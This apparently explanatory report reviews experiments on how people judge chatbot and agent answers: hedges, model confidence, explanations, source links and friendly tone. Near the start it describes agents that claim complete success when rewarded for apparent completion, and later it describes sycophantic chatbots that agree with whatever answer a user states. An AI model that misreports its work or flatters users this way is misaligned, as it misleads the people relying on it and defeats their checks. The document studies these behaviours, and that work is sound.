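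An agent that honestly reports partial success, such as "38 entered, 2 unreadable," is abstaining on the part it could not do. The argument about scoring probably applies here too. If developers reward an agent for tasks that look complete and don't check the result, it earns more reward by claiming success than by admitting that part of the task is unfinished.

None of the experiments described above tested how people review such reports, and neither did any of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate. Their review covers conversational systems, so studies of agents may exist elsewhere. The chatbot results can't be assumed to apply to agents, because someone who asks about a film may have no way to judge the answer, while someone who delegates a task often knows what the finished work should look like. But people delegate work to avoid doing it themselves, and a thorough check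 can take almost as long as the task.

The type of check matters more than the effort. A user who picks five of the 40 invoices at random and looks them up in the accounting system has only about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the two missing entries. Comparing the number of entries in the system with the number of invoices takes a few seconds and is certain to reveal the gap. But the count has to come from the accounting system. If it comes from the agent's summary, the user is comparing two versions of the same claim, as the captain of the Royal Majesty did when he checked the chart against the map.

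In a controlled experiment, researchers could mix false reports with true ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers catch. One group would see only the agent's report, and another would also see an independent record of what had changed.

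## How chatbots word, explain and source their answers

The reply about Monica's car presented the Fiat 500 as fact. The same wrong answer could have begun with "I'm not sure, but", or come with reasons, a link or a friendlier tone. Several common features of chatbot answers make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Ideally, such features would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones.

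### Two ways of saying "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges, which are phrases that express doubt about an answer. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine that used text from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and for the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group had no AI, but everyone could search the internet.

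| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

People without AI did best, which is unsurprising when the AI is right only half the time. When the AI was right, people who saw it without hedges answered correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% without AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If a is the share of questions that the AI gets right, access to it helps when

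a × (88.5 − 77.9) > (1 − a) × (64.7 − 33.0)

so the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time. One reason for this high bar is that 93% of answers without AI drew on people's own internet searches, compared with 19% in the group with unhedged AI answers.

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to agreement and accuracy, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they have the stronger effect. However, the two groups with hedges did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group even suggests that the impersonal hedge had the larger effect:

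| | Wrong answers accepted, unhedged / hedged | Right answers accepted, unhedged / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 56% / 48% | 92% / 89% |
| Impersonal | 67% / 52% | 95% / 83% |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. The impersonal hedge prevented more errors but also led users to reject more right answers. The analysis was exploratory, so the difference between the two wordings may be due to chance.

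The experiment showed no sign that hedging some answers leads users to trust the others more, a worry that also applies to systems that sometimes decline to answer. People who saw impersonal hedges accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, the same share as people who never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges accepted a smaller share, perhaps because the hedges made them warier in general.

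The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Whether such hedges help depends on how often the AI errs. If p is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, a first-person hedge prevents more errors than it causes when

p × 8.4 > (1 − p) × 3.0

where 8.4 and 3.0 are the drops in acceptance of wrong and right answers, in percentage points. This requires p to be above 26%, and for the impersonal hedge the threshold is 43%. In the experiment p was 50%. If a chatbot is wrong only 10% of the time, random hedges would do more harm than good, so the hedges have to fall mainly on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

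A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't show users which ones to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling users where an AI tends to fail worked better. In another study they cite, this helped users catch errors in three kinds of task.

The exact words matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of several dozen phrases:

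| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages in these results are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the range is far wider than in the experiment with medical questions, where people still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. The different choices participants faced may explain this. According to Blanchard and colleagues, participants in the phrase study chose between using the AI's answer and looking the answer up independently. In the medical experiment, participants had to search themselves before they could give a better answer. People may well see a hedge and decide that an answer needs checking, but be unwilling to spend several minutes checking it.

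People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the search engine again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave such hedges out.

### What the model's confidence could tell the reader

To hedge the answers that need it, a chatbot needs some measure of how likely each answer is to be wrong. The probabilities that language models assign to possible answers provide one, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information the text conveys. In its experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

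A small example shows the two things that the researchers measured. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Model's confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The first measure is calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

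The model's calibration error here is zero. If all 100 answers read equally well and a reader gives each an 85% chance of being right, the reader's calibration error is 15 percentage points, because only 70 are right.

The second measure is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores 0.74 and the reader 0.5. A reader who gave every answer a 70% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.5, because they couldn't tell which 30 answers were wrong.

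In the experiments, the models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the models' text conveyed little of the information in their probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Hedges can convey this information. In the example, suppose an answer is worth checking if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A reader who believes that every answer has a 15% chance of being wrong checks none and accepts all 30 errors. If the chatbot hedges the 50 less certain answers and the reader checks those, the reader can catch 25 of the 30 errors but also checks 25 answers that were right.

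Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea indirectly. They had the models word their answers with one of three degrees of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. Participants' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right followed the wording. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

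Yet participants did not answer more questions correctly, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Finding a better answer was easier in the medical experiment, where people could search the internet and anyone who rejected a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question automatically gave the right one.

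Models also have a limited ability to identify their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 for how well models discriminate between their right and wrong answers to realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also has to withhold more than half of its right ones. If the model hedges doubtful answers instead, the user still gets them, but many of the hedged answers will be right.

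This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it hedges 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, a discrimination score of about 0.77. It would hedge 35 wrong answers and 285 right ones, so only 11% of the hedged answers would be wrong. This is below the 26% threshold for the first-person hedge. Hedging would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but less so for a film quiz. Users might also learn to ignore the hedges, as laboratory participants did with false alarms.

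The length of an answer can also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and answers with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants had more confidence in longer answers but were no better at telling which were right. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

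### When an explanation helps

A longer answer usually contains an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, even though an explanation should in principle help readers spot a bad answer. Their experiments used three sets of questions, including the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanations did not increase this gain.

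Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this result is not inevitable, because over-reliance fell in their maze experiments when the explanation was easier to check. They think explanations fail to reduce over-reliance when studying them takes nearly as much work as solving the problem.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, provide a test of both claims. Eighty people, 20 in each group, answered ten law-school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5, whose answers were right for six of the ten. All groups saw its answer, and three also saw something more:

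| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. People who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. Explanations therefore do not always increase acceptance of errors. Even so, this group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, though in some cases they may have rejected the AI's answer and chosen another wrong one.

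The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant, but the evidence on correcting errors is weaker. Each group faced only 80 wrong answers in total. The group that saw ChatGPT's explanations corrected 38 of them, and the group that saw only the answer corrected 22. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test result, to two decimal places, for error correction and for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

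The results were different in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 100 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability of each option corrected 38%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant, and the explanations came with answers from a different AI, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

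A smaller experiment with 27 people avoided this problem by showing the AI's answer before its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not, at 48.8%.

The contrast may be explained by how easily readers can check the explanations in each task. They can compare an explanation of a law-school question with the sentences printed a few lines above, but to check an explanation of a visual puzzle they have to match each phrase to the right part of the picture. This would fit the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues, though nobody has tested it directly. The expert explanations referred to the same sentences and helped less, which seems to count against this account. However, participants rated them as less clear than ChatGPT's (3.7 compared with 4.4 out of 5), and an unclear explanation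 takes more effort to check.

For factual questions, an explanation often gives the reader nothing to check. The reply about Monica's car added that the Fiat suited her practical and resourceful character, which sounds like support but would fit any small car. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how sensible it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects how the model reached its answer). A model can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer or for one it reached in some other way.

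*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the risk for factual questions. The researchers gave 308 people eight questions that laypeople usually get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot that was right half the time gave answers with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

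Developers have little incentive to leave explanations out. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers and that developers often train models on people's preferences. This training can therefore make wrong answers more convincing, even if no one intends it.

### Sources that few people open

In the same experiment, links to sources worked better than explanations. People who saw links accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers more, but links were the only feature tested that improved both.

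Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants in the earlier experiment clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents. That could explain why participants accepted more right answers, but a reputable name would probably also make wrong answers more convincing.

The drop in accepted errors might be explained by a minority of readers who open the sources. Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers without checking and 30% after opening a source. If they open a source in a quarter of cases, overall acceptance falls from 70% to 60%. People may also get clues from a link's web address or title without opening it. In the medical experiment, one participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

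People overstate how much they check sources. Participants in the medical experiment said that they had based 64–72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked on a link in only 31–35% of cases. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. Surveys that ask users whether they check a chatbot's sources will probably overestimate how often they do.

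The experiment with sources also made errors easier to find than real chatbots do. According to Warren and colleagues, the researchers had made sure that the linked pages contained correct information, so anyone who opened a link below a wrong answer could find the error. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often give inaccurate sources or make statements that their sources don't support. A link to an irrelevant page doesn't help readers check the answer, and those who don't open it may take its presence as proof.

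Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, and let them open the two documents behind each verdict with one click, without leaving the page. Some participants saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation of the verdict, or of why the AI was more or less certain, for example because the two documents conflicted. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or recommend more research.

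Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. With an explanation on the screen they used the documents less, but they went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. The people most at risk of accepting an error may therefore be the least likely to look at the evidence against it. (Sun's thesis reprints this experiment, so the two are not separate evidence.)

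The finding that the documents were most useful rests on participants' own reports, and the task was unusual because they had nothing to do but judge claims, with the evidence one click away. In a trial run, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The result still suggests that people will read evidence when doing so takes little effort, as the checking formula predicts. More people would probably read a quoted passage beside the answer than a long page behind a link.

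### Contradictions in the answer

Chatbot answers sometimes contradict themselves. ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice. A contradiction like this is one of the few signs of error that users can spot without knowing the subject or clicking through to a source.

The example comes from a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. In their main experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this finding depends on very few texts. It does suggest that explanations have such mixed effects because consistent ones make wrong answers more convincing,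 while inconsistent ones help people notice the error.

Better models will probably contradict themselves less within a single answer, so users would lose this clue even where the models still make errors. Software could instead ask the model the same question several times and show the user where the answers differ, though this would miss any error that the model repeats every time.

Users can also ask the chatbot again, but in the preliminary study this helped little. When participants went through their questions a second time with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", they changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, partly because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and fell in 8. Checking sources helped more, and participants had done so in 7 of the 11 cases in which they answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong. In one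 of these, ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size for the game of Go, and the participant accepted its calculation until a source showed the mistake.

### Warm and agreeable chatbots

A chatbot's friendly tone may affect whether people believe an answer, though it has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them answers from a chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

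People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. One wrong answer named the Anopheles mosquito, which is a group of species, as the individual man-eating animal that killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat.

Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how far they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the answer and others never did. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people reported more internet searches of their own after a first-person hedge (34% compared with 23%). The two results are compatible because a hedge, unlike a friendly tone, gives people a reason to check a particular answer. Adding links won't help users who never check, so any warning has to be in the answer itself.

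Participants who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. This fits the earlier suggestion to compare answers from several models. However, participants chose their own sources, so those who asked a second AI may already have been better at such questions. They earned 10 pence per question answered, apparently whether or not the answer was right, which gave them little reason to check.

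Other evidence on tone is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth lowered people's sense of risk but did not make them more willing to accept a chatbot. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Greater trust in worse guidance is worrying, but one study of financial advice can't establish that friendlier models generally make more mistakes.

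Agreeableness threatens accuracy more directly than warmth does. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such a model reinforces users' existing beliefs and discourages them from examining its answers critically.

A simple calculation shows how much this can mislead. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and a chatbot on 80%, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

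(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

If the user mentions their own answer first and the chatbot always agrees, the chance that the answer is correct stays at 60%. A user who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident. A user can avoid this by asking "What is the capital of Australia?" rather than "It's Sydney, isn't it?", which invites agreement.

Sycophancy complicates the recommendation to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Judging first protected the student teachers in Yan's experiment, but the advice they saw did not depend on their answers. With a sycophantic chatbot, users should decide first and not tell it their answer.

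### Online participants and real users

Most participants in these experiments were recruited online and answered questions that didn't matter to them. Someone who asks about their own chest pain has a stronger reason to open a source than someone paid a few dollars to answer eight medical questions. But they may also be more anxious for a clear answer and less able to judge it. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether people over-rely on chatbots more or less when they ask about their own lives.

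The chatbots in the experiments were also wrong on 40–50% of the questions, and several of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Today's best models make fewer errors on such questions, and users have had months of mostly good experience with them. A phrase that made people cautious for 20 minutes may have no effect after they have seen it many times.

One study cited by Blanchard and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. Members of the public were given ten medical scenarios and asked to identify the likely condition and decide what kind of care to seek. People helped by a leading language model did worse than the model alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. A model's accuracy on a test therefore doesn't show how well its users will do.
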